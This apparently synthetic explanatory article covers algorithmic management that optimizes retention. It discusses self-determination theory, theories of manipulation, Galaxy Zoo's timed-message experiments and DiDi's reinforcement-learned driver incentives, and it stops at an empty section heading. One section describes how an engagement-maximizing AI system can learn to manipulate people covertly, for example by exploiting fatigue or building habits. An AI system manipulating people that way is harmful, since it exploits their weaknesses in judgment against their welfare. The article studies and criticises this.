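# AI managers that optimize human retention and motivation at work

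## What it means for software to manage motivation and retention

Algorithmic management is the use of software to do a manager's work, such as assigning tasks, setting schedules, and evaluating, rewarding and dismissing people. *Algorithmic Management and the Future of Human Work* (Konjen, 2025) treats the ride-hailing company Uber as one of the earliest and most studied examples. The practice has spread from such platforms, where software does nearly all of the managing, to truck fleets, shops and office workers at home. Researchers still disagree about what the term should cover. According to *The impact of perceived algorithmic management on employees' physical and mental health* (2026), some see it mainly as a system of oversight built on continuous tracking and automatic scoring, while others emphasize the software's capacity to make decisions without human involvement.

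Some of this software has the narrower task of keeping people working. It estimates who is about to stop for the day or quit for good, then sends a message, raises a bonus, forms a team, starts a contest or offers help. The goal is called retention, which means people staying for the rest of a session, on a platform or in a job. Attrition means people leaving, and firms usually state it as a rate over a period.

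### How the loop works

Most of these systems run the same loop. Software records behaviour, such as log-ins, pauses, refused tasks and the time since the last break. A statistical model trained on the records of earlier workers uses this data to predict, for example, how likely a person is to log off in the next ten minutes or resign within six months. A policy, the machine-learning term for a rule that selects an action for each situation, then chooses an intervention, which may be to do nothing. The software logs what the person does next, and engineers or the learning algorithm shift the policy towards whatever seemed to work.

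"Seemed" matters here, because a worker who stays after a message might have stayed anyway. What the operator needs to know is the uplift, the change in a person's chance of staying that the intervention causes:

uplift = P(stays, with the intervention) − P(stays, without it)

The worker most likely to quit can be different from the one with the highest uplift. Suppose one worker has an 80% chance of quitting this month because he is moving abroad, and a bonus wouldn't change that. Another has a 30% chance, which the same bonus would cut to 15%. A system that ranks people by risk wastes the bonus on the first worker. Nobody can observe the same person both with and without the intervention, so the cleanest way to estimate uplift is a field experiment, in which the operator gives the intervention to a random part of the workforce and withholds it from the rest. Comparing the two groups could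 also show how the intervention affected people's pay, sleep or skill, if somebody collects the data.

Employers want to retain workers because recruiting and training a replacement costs money, and a newcomer is usually slower for a while. A platform that cannot order anyone to work a shift has another reason, since it needs enough people logged in at any moment to serve its customers. Its interests can then conflict with the workers'. At Uber, for example, an additional driver can benefit the company but hurt the other drivers. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019) explain in *Online Manipulation* that the company gains when many drivers serve many riders quickly and cheaply, whereas drivers prefer the higher prices that come when there are many riders and few drivers.

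Retention is an ambiguous measure because people stay for different reasons. They may stay because the work is good, because leaving would put their rent or visa at risk, or because somebody steered them into staying. These reasons look the same in a log file. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) counts it as a harm when a platform's design keeps people there after they want to leave, even if each occasion takes little time, because the lost time adds up over years. That argument concerns people scrolling through content. It is harder to apply to paid work because the extra time also earns money, so whether the worker is worse off depends on how much she earned and what else she would have done.

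"Engagement" also has two meanings. In system logs it means time spent or tasks done, while in psychology it means energy and absorption in the work. A driver in the eleventh hour of her shift scores high on the logged measure but may feel no energy or absorption.

### What makes people want to work

To explain what motivates people to work the hours they do, most researchers in this area use self-determination theory, which the psychologists Edward Deci and Richard Ryan set out in the 1980s. Its central claim is that motivation and wellbeing depend on three needs: autonomy (acting by one's own choice), competence (being effective and getting better), and relatedness (being connected to other people). People can act autonomously while working with others or following instructions, as a nurse does when she follows a protocol because she agrees with it.

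Many older theories of motivation deal only with how much of it a worker has. Deci and Ryan's followers distinguish kinds of motivation, ordered by how far a person has accepted the reason for working as her own. *Self-determination theory in the workplace* (Gagné, Olafsen and colleagues, 2026), a review that maps 1,192 articles, defines six kinds. The examples on the right are invented.

| Kind of motivation | Reason for doing the work | Why a call-centre agent takes one more call |
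|---|---|---|
| Amotivation | None | She doesn't; she lets it ring |
| External regulation | To get a reward or avoid a punishment | The bonus starts at forty calls |
| Introjected regulation | To protect one's self-regard | She would be ashamed to finish below her team |
| Identified regulation | The work seems important | The caller's heating is off and it is January |
| Integrated regulation | The work is part of who one is | Helping people is how she sees herself |
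| Intrinsic motivation | Interest and enjoyment | She likes untangling faults |

Researchers group external and introjected regulation as controlled motivation, and the last three rows as autonomous motivation. The middle of the table matters more for management than the bottom, because few people enjoy every task in a job, and Gagné and colleagues report from earlier meta-analyses (studies that pool the results of many others) that identified regulation explains performance better than enjoyment does. External regulation had negligible effects on performance and negative effects on wellbeing. Introjection, or motivation by shame and pride, was associated with better performance and worse wellbeing, so a system that maximizes performance might encourage it.

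Rewards can strengthen or weaken motivation. According to the theory, a reward has an informational aspect, which can tell people how well they are doing and so support their sense of competence, and a controlling aspect, which they can feel as pressure to comply and which reduces their autonomy. A £20 payment to the same call-centre agent is mostly information about her skill if it arrives after a difficult week with a note about the three faults she solved that nobody else could. If her screen has shown her all week how many more calls she needs to earn the £20, and the count resets on Monday, the payment is mostly pressure, even though the sum and possibly the number of calls are the same. A finding that "bonuses work" or "badges work" therefore reveals little about motivation unless one knows how the firm presented them and what people had to do to get them.

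The workplace evidence for self-determination theory is extensive but has a consistent weakness. *Self‐Determination Theory and Workplace Outcomes* (Hagger and McAnally Star, 2026) pooled 192 studies of 93,552 people. The autonomous kinds of motivation had correlations of 0.19 to 0.49 with psychological engagement with work, wellbeing, job performance and job satisfaction, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Squaring those correlations shows that one measure accounts for about 4% to 24% of the variation in the other. The controlled kinds had no reliable correlation with any of the four outcomes.

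Hagger and McAnally Star then fitted a model that estimates the link between each motive and each outcome while holding the other motives constant. A coefficient of 0.5 in this model means that people one standard deviation higher on the motive are half a standard deviation higher on the outcome.

| Motive | Turnover | Burnout | Wellbeing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intrinsic motivation | −0.26 | −0.16 | 0.38 |
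| Identified regulation | −0.21 | −0.27 | 0.70 |
| Introjected regulation | 0.52 | 0.17 (not reliable) | −0.32 |
| External regulation | 0.07 (not reliable) | 0.33 | −0.02 (not reliable) |

In the bottom row, working for rewards or from fear of penalties was associated with burnout but had no reliable link to turnover. This matters for retention software because, if this pattern holds, a firm could use bonuses and warnings to motivate its staff and wear them out without seeing anything unusual in its attrition figures. Employees' sense that their leaders supported the three needs also had a stronger total indirect link, through needs and motives, with wellbeing (0.54) than with turnover (−0.17), so a company that tracks only departures would miss most of the good a supportive manager seems to do. The large coefficient for introjection and turnover is less trustworthy because the plain correlation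 between the two did not differ from zero, and the effect appears only after the model adjusts for the other motives.

All of this evidence is correlational. In 157 of the 192 studies, the researchers surveyed people only once, and employees reported nearly all the outcomes themselves. Someone in a good mood may rate her boss, her motivation and her wellbeing highly at the same time, and a satisfied worker may come to see an indifferent boss as supportive. Employees who say they want to leave may also end up staying. Interventions that raise support for the needs provide better evidence on causes, and Gagné and colleagues cite meta-analyses in which these improved both motivation and outcomes. But these interventions typically train human managers. It is a reasonable hypothesis that the same support helps when it comes from software, but it is an extrapolation from this evidence.

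Software, as employers have mostly used it, does not look promising for motivation. Constant measurement leads workers to focus on whatever the system counts. Rankings turn colleagues into rivals, and with fewer supervisors there is often nobody to ask for help. Software could strengthen workers' sense of competence by giving quick, precise feedback, or weaken it by changing the scoring so often that what they learned last month is useless. Parent-Rocheleau, Gagné and Bujold (2024), in *A self-determination theory framework to develop motivation-enhancing algorithmic management*, define algorithmic management as a system of control and are not surprised that studies report damage to workers' autonomy. But they object to research that treats this damage as inevitable, and they propose a framework of characteristics and practices that would satisfy workers' needs for autonomy, competence and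 relatedness.

Such a design might support autonomy by explaining why the software assigned a task and letting the worker refuse without a hidden penalty. To support competence, it might compare people with their own past work against a fixed standard. Relatedness probably requires a person who answers the phone. Some evidence suggests that such choices matter. Bujold (2021) found that truck drivers who received explanations of why and how an algorithmic system worked had less intention of quitting, apparently because they thought its procedures and results were fairer. *How and why does algorithmic management influence gig-worker motivation?* (Gagne, 2023) also describes a survey of more than 600 app workers, which found that algorithmic management did not by itself change their motivational experiences.

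### When influence becomes manipulation

Self-determination theory separates better motives from worse ones, but it does not settle which ways of influencing people are legitimate. That is a question for philosophy. *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as intentionally and covertly influencing someone's decisions by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how that person decides. Influence is covert if the person is not aware of it and could not easily become aware of it by trying. Most writers on digital systems now start from this definition.

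The definition distinguishes manipulation from persuasion, which gives people reasons to weigh, and from coercion, which removes their acceptable options. Persuasion and coercion both happen in the open. On this view, lying is one way to manipulate people. Others include playing on their desires, their fears or the mental shortcuts everybody uses, without stating anything false. Nudges deliberately change the setting of a choice but leave every option available, and Susser and colleagues think only some of them are manipulative. They do not count a nutrition label as manipulative, because it helps people reflect. Putting the salad at eye level plausibly is, because it works outside awareness and uses a bias. Susser and colleagues add that a manipulative nudge may still be justified if it does enough good.

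They also explain that software is well suited to this because it collects data showing when a particular person is easiest to influence, and can change what that person sees on screen at that moment. A foreman with thirty staff might know that one of them hates to leave a job unfinished, but a platform can infer and test this for every driver in a city.

A serious objection is that much manipulation is visible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, substantially revised 2026) gives the examples of nagging, peer pressure and guilt trips, which people ordinarily call manipulative even though they are hard to miss. Klenk's *(Online) Manipulation* supports the objection with cases from other philosophers. In one, a father who dislikes his daughter's plan to visit New York tells her all weekend that her parents will be sick with fear, until she cancels.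 In another, a man competing for a promotion against a recovering alcoholic drinks in front of her and offers her drinks, without hiding why.

Susser and colleagues reply that in most such cases someone has probably tried to hide the tactic and failed. Once the target sees the influence, she can weigh it like any other fact she knows, so strictly speaking the manipulation has not succeeded. This fits the father's case badly, because his daughter knows exactly what he is doing and cancels anyway.

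Klenk considers, then rejects, an argument for requiring manipulation to be covert. A target who sees the influence may go along willingly, in which case it is hard to say what was wrong, or unwillingly, which sounds like coercion. Requiring secrecy keeps manipulation distinct from both. Klenk instead defines manipulation as careless influence, and later renamed this indifference in *Rethinking Manipulation* because "careless" suggested laziness. On this view, manipulators choose a means of influence for its effect, regardless of whether it reveals any reasons to the other person.

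The indifference view may be too broad when applied to retention software. A policy that learns from minutes worked selects every message for its effect on minutes worked. Even when a message is true and useful, that isn't why the policy selected it. The indifference view would therefore make the message suspect, which seems strange if the worker benefited from it. The hidden-influence view is too narrow, since it doesn't count an open guilt trip as manipulation. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (Franklin, Tomei and Gorman, 2023) treats covertness as a good proxy for manipulation that is sometimes wrong. For workplace systems, it seems wisest to call influence manipulative if it works by being hidden or by exploiting a weakness in judgment, rather than by giving reasons or better options.

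Klenk allows that software that runs on its own, such as a recommender system built to keep users engaged, may itself count as a manipulator. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) examines how a system could manipulate people without any human intending it, when its designers only told it to maximize something. The paper analyses the problem in terms of incentives, intent, covertness and harm.

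A system has an incentive to influence people if doing so raises the reward it receives in training, even if nobody planned for it to do so. Suppose software sends messages to a worker and is rewarded for the minutes she then works. A policy that maximizes only the minutes she works after the next message gains by matching that message to her current state, such as being tired, short of money or two jobs from a target. A policy that maximizes all her future minutes also gains by changing her later states, because a worker with a habit is easier to keep. Carroll and colleagues therefore regard long horizons as giving more room for manipulation. Their example is a recommender system that steers viewers into a long video series, which they keep watching after they lose interest because of the time they have already spent on it.

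A system with an incentive to manipulate people may not do so, because it may have too little data or training to learn how. Carroll and colleagues therefore add intent as a criterion, meaning only that the system can be understood as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects an objective. They do not attribute a mind to the system, and they still hold its designers responsible. *Manipulation and the AI Act* suggests a more legal approach, imputing intent from the designers' aims or from effects they could have foreseen, much as in negligence.

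Covertness is hard to measure because asking workers whether a system influenced them may prompt them to say yes, and engineers do not always understand what their own system has learned. Harm is also hard to measure because it requires a comparison with what would have happened otherwise. One definition that Carroll and colleagues discuss counts an action as harmful if the person would have been better off overall without it. For a message to workers, the untreated group in a field experiment provides that comparison. *Autonomy and online manipulation*, a reply to Susser and colleagues, argues that even if an online technology is manipulative, whether it undermines people's autonomy is an empirical question that has to be tested.

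### Five questions for any system

These arguments yield five questions to put to any software that manages motivation or retention.

1. **What does it maximize?** Minutes, tasks, profit and skill are different targets, and incentives follow the target.
2. **Which lever does it use?** Help, information and better pay work differently from shame, or from a target that moves as the worker approaches it.
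3. **Would the lever still work if the worker understood it?** This catches hidden influence. It does not catch open guilt trips, so it cannot replace the question about the lever.
4. **What does the worker keep when the operator switches the system off?** Skill, savings and colleagues last. Points usually don't.
5. **Did anyone measure the worker's welfare?** Retention cannot stand in for it, for the reasons above.

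In a hypothetical example, a food courier who has been riding for six hours opens the app's menu to log off. One version of the app displays: "You've been out six hours. After ten, couriers here average £9 an hour, down from £14 at dinner time. Log off whenever you like; it won't affect tomorrow's slots." Another displays: "Don't stop now! You're 2 drops from a 20-drop streak, and hungry families nearby are counting on you." The streak pays nothing, and the software set it at 20 because this courier's records show that he rarely stops within two deliveries of a target.

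The first message works better the more the courier understands it, and it teaches him which hours pay well. The second uses a streak and a guilt trip. The streak would probably stop motivating him if he knew how the app had chosen the number 20, but the line about hungry families is an open guilt trip and might well work even after he recognizes it. To find out whether he was better off for continuing to ride, someone would have to compare his earnings, rest and accidents with those of couriers who saw no message. If the app's policy learns only from minutes ridden, it will probably soon stop sending the first message, because that message leads some couriers to go home.

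## Galaxy Zoo: messages timed to keep volunteers from leaving

Galaxy Zoo is a website where volunteers sort photographs of galaxies by shape. It began in 2007 with images from the Sloan Digital Sky Survey and belongs to Zooniverse, the largest platform for citizen science, in which members of the public collect or analyse research data. Volunteers are unpaid, have no set hours and can leave by closing a browser tab. Since nobody stays because of rent, a visa or a boss, the effect of messages alone is easier to see.

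On the version of Galaxy Zoo that opened in 2012, more than 30% of volunteers classified fewer than ten galaxies, and most never returned for a second session (Segal, Gal and colleagues, 2016, *Intervention Strategies for Increasing Engagement in Crowdsourcing*). Together these casual volunteers do a substantial share of the work, so the project would gain a lot if each did a little more.

Volunteers mostly have ordinary reasons for leaving. Segal, Simpson and colleagues (2015), in *Improving Productivity in Citizen Science through Controlled Intervention*, invited 3,000 Zooniverse volunteers to take a survey and got 257 responses. Of those who explained why they had stopped, 66% named distraction, time pressure, work, family or other leisure. But 82% of respondents had also felt "classification anxiety", the worry that their mistakes would spoil the science, and about a quarter of those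 said it had led them to quit a project or the whole site. This worry is mistaken, because many volunteers classify each image and statistical methods correct for individual errors. The percentages are rough, since fewer than 9% of those invited responded. Still, software can plausibly help volunteers who stop because they think they are doing damage, while those who stop for ordinary reasons have no problem for it to solve.

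The same team emailed lapsed volunteers from 16 projects to reassure them about mistakes and point them to other projects. More of them came back than in a control group that got no email. The Galaxy Zoo experiments were designed to reach volunteers before they left.

### Predicting when a volunteer will stop

The prediction method came from *Why Stop Now?* (Mao, Kamar and Horvitz, 2013), a study of 34 million votes cast by 100,000 Galaxy Zoo volunteers. Each time a volunteer classified a galaxy, the researchers' software computed nearly 150 features of her behaviour and predicted whether she would soon stop. They tried several definitions of "soon" but concentrated on whether she would stop within the next 20 galaxies and stay away for at least half an hour.

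Messages sent at random would reach a volunteer who is about to leave 14% of the time. If the operator contacts only the 0.1% of cases that the model ranks as most likely to leave, 85% of the messages reach such volunteers. The figure falls to 72% for the top 1% and 44% for the top 10%, so reaching more of the volunteers who are about to leave means interrupting more who would have carried on. Mao and colleagues excluded anyone with fewer than ten sessions, and newcomers are harder to predict than regulars.

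For live use, Segal and colleagues cut the model down to the 16 most informative features and asked it whether the volunteer would stop within five minutes. They built and tested it on a million classifications by 13,475 people. The most useful features were:

- the volunteer's average session length so far
- her average time per galaxy in the current session
- how many sessions she had done
- how long the current session had lasted
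- how her number of galaxies in this session compared with her recent sessions

These features describe a volunteer's pace and habits, but not whether she is bored, worried or enjoying herself. The software intervened when the predicted probability of leaving passed 0.5, a threshold the team chose as a compromise between missing people who were about to leave and bothering people who were staying.

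A model like this estimates how likely volunteers are to leave, but only an experiment could show whether a message could persuade those it flagged to stay.

### The 2015 experiment

The team wrote three messages with Galaxy Zoo's administrators, each aimed at a reason for losing interest that earlier research had identified.

| Message | What it told the volunteer | What it was meant to address |
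|---|---|---|
| Helpful | Please don't stop yet; you have been extremely helpful and your votes aid the science | Doubt that one's own work matters |
| Community | Thousands of people take part every month; come and discuss the images on the forum | Lack of contact with others |
| Anxiety | The project combines answers statistically, so don't worry about being right | Fear of making mistakes |

A message slid onto the screen at most once per session, for up to 15 seconds, and volunteers could refuse all later ones. From 10 August to 20 September 2015, the software randomly assigned arriving volunteers to seven groups. Each message had one group that saw it when the model predicted they would leave and another that saw it at random times. The seventh group saw no messages. The team adjusted the random schedule so that all six message groups would get nearly the same number of messages. Otherwise,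 the number of messages could explain a difference between the groups. The reported total is 3,377 volunteers, three-quarters of them new to the site, but the group sizes in the paper add up to 3,967.

Volunteers who saw the "helpful" message at the predicted moment classified 19.6% more galaxies than those who saw the same words at random times, a statistically significant difference. The groups with random timing did no better than the group with no messages. Segal and colleagues report no significant gain from the community or anxiety message with either timing. They suspect the community message, which linked to the forum, gave people who were losing interest a way to leave the task. They also think one reassuring sentence may be too little to relieve anxiety.

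The 19.6% is the gain from well-timed messages over randomly timed ones, which isn't quite the gain over sending nothing. It could also be due to luck. With three messages, there are three comparisons of timed and random delivery, so even if timing made no difference, there would be about a 14% chance of at least one passing the usual 5% significance threshold. Later experiments with the same message make luck a less likely explanation.

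The message asked volunteers not to stop, but it did not measurably lengthen their sessions. No group spent more time on the site than the control group's average of 871 seconds, or about 14 and a half minutes. Volunteers in the successful group classified more galaxies because they worked faster, taking 26 seconds per galaxy after the message against 33.5 seconds in the control group. Some of this difference may be an artefact, since the 26 seconds covers only the part of a session after the message, when people have had practice, and Segal and colleagues do not say whether the control figure covers a similar stage.

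Volunteers who worked faster could have been less careful. Galaxy Zoo has no answer key, so the team compared each group's answers with those that all earlier volunteers had given for the same galaxies, and found no significant difference between groups. This comparison would probably detect people clicking at random, but it is a poor measure of whether anyone was getting better at reading the images.

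A second experiment, over Christmas 2015, tested how high the predicted probability of a volunteer leaving should be before the system sends a message. It involved 1,290 volunteers and compared thresholds of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, using only the "helpful" message. All three groups contributed more than people who got no message, and the 0.5 group contributed significantly more than the other two. That is plausible because volunteers could get only one message per session. A low threshold uses the message on people who are still happily working, while with a high one many people leave before the prediction reaches it.

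### A policy that can wait

The 2015 rule always sent the same message and accounted for only the next five minutes. Segal, Gal and colleagues (2018), in *Optimizing Interventions via Offline Policy Evaluation*, replaced it with reinforcement learning, in which software learns a policy from the rewards that follow its actions. After each galaxy, the policy could send one of the three messages or none, still with a limit of one message per session.

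The reward was 1 for every galaxy classified, regardless of quality, and 0 otherwise. The paper's general description also allows a reward for quality, but the Galaxy Zoo system didn't use one. Rewards lost 5% of their value for each galaxy further ahead, so a classification 14 galaxies ahead was worth about half as much as the next one. Only rewards within the current session counted, so the policy gained nothing from building a habit that would bring volunteers back the next day, unlike a system that maximizes months of use.

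The software chose each action based on the volunteer's current state. A full record of her activity would be unique to her, leaving no earlier cases to learn from. The team's method therefore searched for a coarser description and selected four features: galaxies done this session, active time this session, time per galaxy, and the predicted probability of leaving. Each feature had a cut-off, and a volunteer was either above or below it. One state, for example, covered people who had done a lot, worked slowly and were unlikely to leave.

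The data came from earlier trials, covering 5,305 users and 7,168 messages, in which the software sent messages at random. If it had messaged only people who looked likely to leave, their low output afterwards would have made the messages look harmful. Because the messages were random, the data show what typically follows a message, or no message, in each state.

The policy then compares the value of sending the best message now with the value of waiting:

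V(s) = the larger of M(s) and 1 + 0.95 × Σ P(s′ | s) × V(s′)

V(s) is the value of being in state s. M(s) is the average number of discounted classifications that follow the best message sent in that state, including the current one. On the waiting side, the volunteer classifies one galaxy, which earns 1, and moves to a new state s′ with probability P(s′ | s). If she leaves, the value of her next state is zero. (The equation printed in the paper leaves out the 1 and the discount, which its other definitions supply.)

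Here is a small invented example. A volunteer is working steadily, and a message now would be worth 9. If the software waits for one galaxy, there is an 80% chance that she will still be steady and a 20% chance that she will be flagging. A message to a flagging volunteer is worth 8. The value of waiting is

1 + 0.95 × (0.8 × 10.5 + 0.2 × 8) = 10.5

so the software waits. The 10.5 appears on both sides because a volunteer who is still steady after the next galaxy presents the same choice again. The algorithm starts from a guess and repeats the calculation until the number stops changing.

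Now suppose she starts to flag and has a 50% chance of leaving after each galaxy. If she stays, she is still flagging. Waiting is worth 1 + 0.95 × (0.5 × 8) = 4.8, less than the 8 from sending a message now, so the software sends it. The timing depends on how well messages work later on. If a message to a flagging volunteer were worth only 5, waiting in the steady state would be worth 1 + 0.95 × (0.8 × 9 + 0.2 × 5) = 8.79. Sending a message now would be worth 9, so the software would interrupt her while she was still working happily.

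### Checking a policy before using it

A bad policy wastes volunteers' time and might drive them away, so the team wanted to estimate how well a candidate would perform before anyone met it. This is offline policy evaluation. Their method, importance sampling, reuses old sessions but changes how much each one counts:

weight = P(logged actions | new policy) ÷ P(logged actions | random policy)

Suppose the random policy sent the "helpful" message at a certain point in 10 of 100 sessions, and the new policy would always send it there. Those 10 sessions show what would have happened under the new policy, so each gets a weight of 1 ÷ 0.1 = 10, and the other 90 get zero. The software multiplies the probabilities for every decision in a session, and few old sessions match the new policy throughout. A handful of unusually keen volunteers can then change the estimate a lot.

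Segal and colleagues measured the error in these estimates by building a simulator of Galaxy Zoo, where they could compute the true value of any policy. The errors were large, sometimes even for policies that closely resembled the random one. To correct for this, the software used a separate set of old sessions. For each state, it compared what had followed the policy's chosen action with what had followed each of the other messages, or no message for the rest of the session. If an alternative had done better, it replaced the original choice. In one state, this changed the community message to the anxiety message.

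The correction seems to have increased contributions. The policies were tested live with 1,833 volunteers in the summer of 2017. Among those who had a single session and received a message, volunteers under the corrected policy contributed significantly more than those under the uncorrected one. Computing the policy took about three and a half hours on a MacBook Air.

### Testing the 69% gain

The main trial ran from 8 May to 21 June 2017 with a reported 3,383 volunteers. They were split into four groups, which got messages chosen by the learned policy, messages chosen by the 2015 rule, random messages or no messages. The learned policy sent the "helpful" message 56% of the time, the community message 32% and the anxiety message 12%. Segal and colleagues report that volunteers under the learned policy made 69% more contributions than those under the 2015 rule, who made more than those who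 got random messages or none.

The 69% figure compares only part of each group. In both groups, the analysis included only volunteers who had received a message. In the learned-policy group, they also had to have received at least one community or anxiety message, because these messages distinguished the new policy from the old. The policy itself determined who met this second condition, which was applied after randomization and to only one group. Random assignment therefore doesn't guarantee that the volunteers being compared were similar.

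The filter could inflate the result in two ways. First, the policy chose messages based on how a volunteer was behaving and, at least before correction, sent the community message to productive people who were unlikely to leave. Second, volunteers who return often have more chances to receive one of the required messages. For example, suppose messages have no effect, and half the volunteers in each group do one session of 20 galaxies while the other half do four sessions totalling 80, for an average of 50. Each session brings one message, with a 44% chance that it is of the community or anxiety type. The filter keeps 44% of the one-session volunteers but about 90% of the four-session volunteers, which raises the average to about 60 and makes the learned policy appear 21% better than an equally good rule.

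The example doesn't show that the 69% is spurious. The true gain could be large, and the policy may have found useful moments for messages that did nothing when sent at random. But we can't know the size of the effect without comparing all the volunteers assigned to each group, regardless of which messages they saw. The 2015 result is smaller but more credible.

### What the volunteers knew

As safeguards, administrators insisted on a single message per session and a way for volunteers to refuse more. The stakes were also low, since the worst likely outcome was that a volunteer would spend a few minutes looking at galaxies when she might have done something else.

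The wording is harder to defend. "Please don't stop just yet" is a plea, and it appeared just when the software expected the person to leave. The praise that followed was the same for everyone, including newcomers who had done very little. In self-determination theory's terms, it gave volunteers almost no information about their competence, because it did not depend on anything they had done well. The anxiety message was more supportive because it corrected a mistaken belief that troubled many people. It produced no detectable gain in output. It may still have made some volunteers feel better, but nobody asked them whether it did.

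Volunteers also did not know what the messages were for. Galaxy Zoo's *Messaging Test* (2015) announced a trial of a new messaging system and mentioned the opt-out. A debrief added later to the same page disclosed that the project was titled "Alleviating disengagement in Zooniverse" and had measured how the messages' content and timing affected participation. The debrief explains that telling volunteers this would have affected the results. That is a normal reason to withhold an experiment's purpose, but it also means the researchers could not count on the messages working the same way on people who understood them. Volunteers could see that a message asked them to stay, but not that the researchers had used a model to time it. The same words had no detectable effect when sent at random times.

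When Galaxy Zoo published the results in July 2018, some volunteers objected. One asked why it had taken so long to tell the "lab rats", and another complained that the project was altering volunteers' behaviour. The same month, Zooniverse (2018) changed its procedure for studies run by its Oxford team. Volunteers would get a debrief once data collection ended and could withdraw their data before the analysis. A commenter there was content, having always assumed that the site ran such tests.

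The experiments measured the number of galaxies classified, the minutes spent and the agreement between answers. They did not measure enjoyment, learning or whether anyone regretted staying, so they cannot show whether the extra work was good for the volunteers.

### Later tests with volunteers and paid workers

By 2019 a neural network could classify the easy galaxies, and Galaxy Zoo offered a new workflow that sent volunteers mainly the hard ones. The team's next experiment used messages about this new system. The messages appeared at the start of a session rather than when volunteers seemed about to leave. This time Galaxy Zoo's *Machine Learning Messaging Experiment* told volunteers in advance that the messages were part of an experiment and that they could opt out.

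In *A new Workflow for Human-AI Collaboration in Citizen Science*, Segal, Gal and colleagues (2022) randomly assigned the volunteers who chose this workflow to one of four messages or to none. The most successful message said that computers were handling the easy galaxies and the project needed people for the hard ones, and it let volunteers decide how long to stay. Those who saw it classified 46 galaxies on average, against 36 with no message, and came back for 4.1 sessions instead of 3.1, but did no more per session. This is better evidence of retention than the 2015 study offers.

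The result probably makes the messages look somewhat more effective than they were, because Segal and colleagues dropped the 456 people (9.2% of participants) who opted out of them. Only someone who had seen a message could opt out, so the analysis removed irritated volunteers from the message groups but none from the comparison group. The opt-out rate is also the closest these studies come to measuring annoyance.

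Nobody appears to have published a comparable field test of messages written by a language model. *Grand Challenges for the Convergence of Computational and Citizen Science Research* (Fortson, Shanley et al., 2026), a research agenda with contributors from Zooniverse, calls personalized real-time feedback necessary for volunteers' retention, accuracy and learning. It lists systems that provide such feedback and research on long-term engagement among the things the field still lacks.

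Recent work on food-rescue charities, whose volunteers drive surplus food from donors to people who need it, gives more weight to the harm of interrupting volunteers. *Global Rewards in Restless Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024) models each volunteer as either engaged or not, and this can change with or without a notification. The software may notify only 50 of 100 volunteers about a trip, because too many notifications burn people out, and its reward counts both completed trips and the share of volunteers who remain engaged. The tests used situations modelled on real data. *Contextual Budget Bandit for Food Rescue Volunteer Engagement* (2025) extends this approach by letting the number of notifications vary, so that an efficient policy does not neglect some districts.

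A language model can also help without writing to volunteers. The system in *RescueLens* (2025) sorts the comments that volunteers leave after each trip for 412 Food Rescue, an American charity, so that its organizers can find problems and act on them. One organizer told the researchers that the staff could not keep track of feedback involving 800 recipients and 500 donors. If volunteers are quitting because a loading dock is always locked, getting it unlocked would help more than a message about how helpful they have been.

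For paid online tasks, *In Crowd Veritas* (2025) offers evidence mostly about money. One study it reviews found that milestone bonuses were the most effective way to keep workers going through a continuous series of tasks. In another, pay affected whether people abandoned a task but not whether they returned for a second round of the study. Pay may therefore help keep people working until a task is finished without making them more likely to come back for another.

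Mao and colleagues predicted in 2013 that models of engagement would spread to paid work. Segal and colleagues ended their 2018 paper by urging vigilance about methods that optimize people's engagement for financial or political gain. Since then, companies have built chatbots that plead with users not to leave, and ride-hailing platforms have used machine learning to set incentives for drivers who depend on the income.

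## DiDi: learned incentives and driver teams

DiDi Chuxing, founded in 2012, is the dominant ride-hailing company in China. Its drivers choose when to log in, much as Galaxy Zoo's volunteers do, but they drive for a living. Ai, Chen and colleagues report in *Putting Teams into the Gig Economy* that drivers keep 81% of the revenue they bring in, and describe low engagement among drivers as one of DiDi's persistent problems. Engagement here means time and trips, as recorded in system logs. DiDi has tried to raise it with personal incentive programmes and team contests.

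### Learning from simulated drivers

Every day, DiDi's software recommends a programme to each driver and then adjusts it based on the driver's response. *Environment Reconstruction with Hidden Confounders for Reinforcement Learning based Recommendation* (Shang, Qin and colleagues, 2019) describes the programmes only in general terms, as a way to help drivers finish more orders. The team wanted to use reinforcement learning to choose the programmes, but learning by trial and error on real drivers would have taken a huge number of costly trials. They instead built simulated drivers from past logs and trained the software on those.

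The simulator can learn false effects from the logs. Suppose DiDi offered large bonuses on days when a stadium had a match, and drivers finished 18 orders on those days instead of the usual 14. The crowds might account for three of the extra orders and the bonus for one. If the logs don't record the match, the simulator will attribute all four to the bonus, and a policy trained on it will pay large bonuses on quiet days for few extra orders. Galaxy Zoo's researchers avoided this problem by learning from messages sent at random, but DiDi had chosen its past programmes deliberately.

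Shang and colleagues therefore gave the simulation three parts, each a neural network:

- The platform part sees a driver's characteristics and latest response, and selects a programme.
- The hidden part sees the same information and the programme, and produces an adjustment that stands for influences nobody recorded.
- The driver part sees all of this and produces the driver's response.

The three parts generate an imaginary history from the first step of a real driver's record. Another network, the discriminator, estimates the probability D that a given step came from the real logs. The parts receive a reward of −log(1 − D), which is about 2.3 when D is 0.9 and about 0.1 when D is 0.1. The software adjusts the parts to increase this reward, trains the discriminator again on real and imaginary steps, and repeats the cycle until the imaginary drivers are hard to tell from real ones. Since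 no data exist on the hidden influences, the software trains the hidden part and the driver part as one unit, whose inputs and outputs both appear in the logs.

This solution is partial because the hidden part works only from recorded information, so it can represent outside influences only if they leave a pattern in the logs. Checks on later data gave mixed results. The simulated trend in finished orders had a correlation of 0.79 with the real one, slightly below the 0.81 without the hidden part. For drivers' income, including the hidden part raised the correlation from 0.79 to 0.86.

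The live test is better evidence. In three cities, the team randomly assigned half the drivers to programmes chosen by the new policy and the other half to programmes chosen by DiDi's existing policy. Drivers under the new policy finished 11.7% more orders, and their total income was 8.7% higher. The gain in orders ranged from 10% to 18% across the cities. Shang and colleagues call the improvements significant but give no margins of error for them.

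Orders rose by more than income, so drivers earned about 2.7% less per order. Shorter trips are one possible explanation. The paper doesn't report hours, so we can't tell whether drivers earned more per hour. Their hourly income rose by 8.7% if their hours stayed the same, but fell by 2.7% if their hours grew in line with their orders. Under a policy that aims at finished orders, both outcomes count as equally good, and a driver's rest and fuel savings don't count at all.

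The two groups also competed for the same passengers, so drivers under the new policy may have taken some of their additional orders from drivers in the other half of the test. If so, the gain would shrink once DiDi gave every driver the new policy.

### Teams competing for cash

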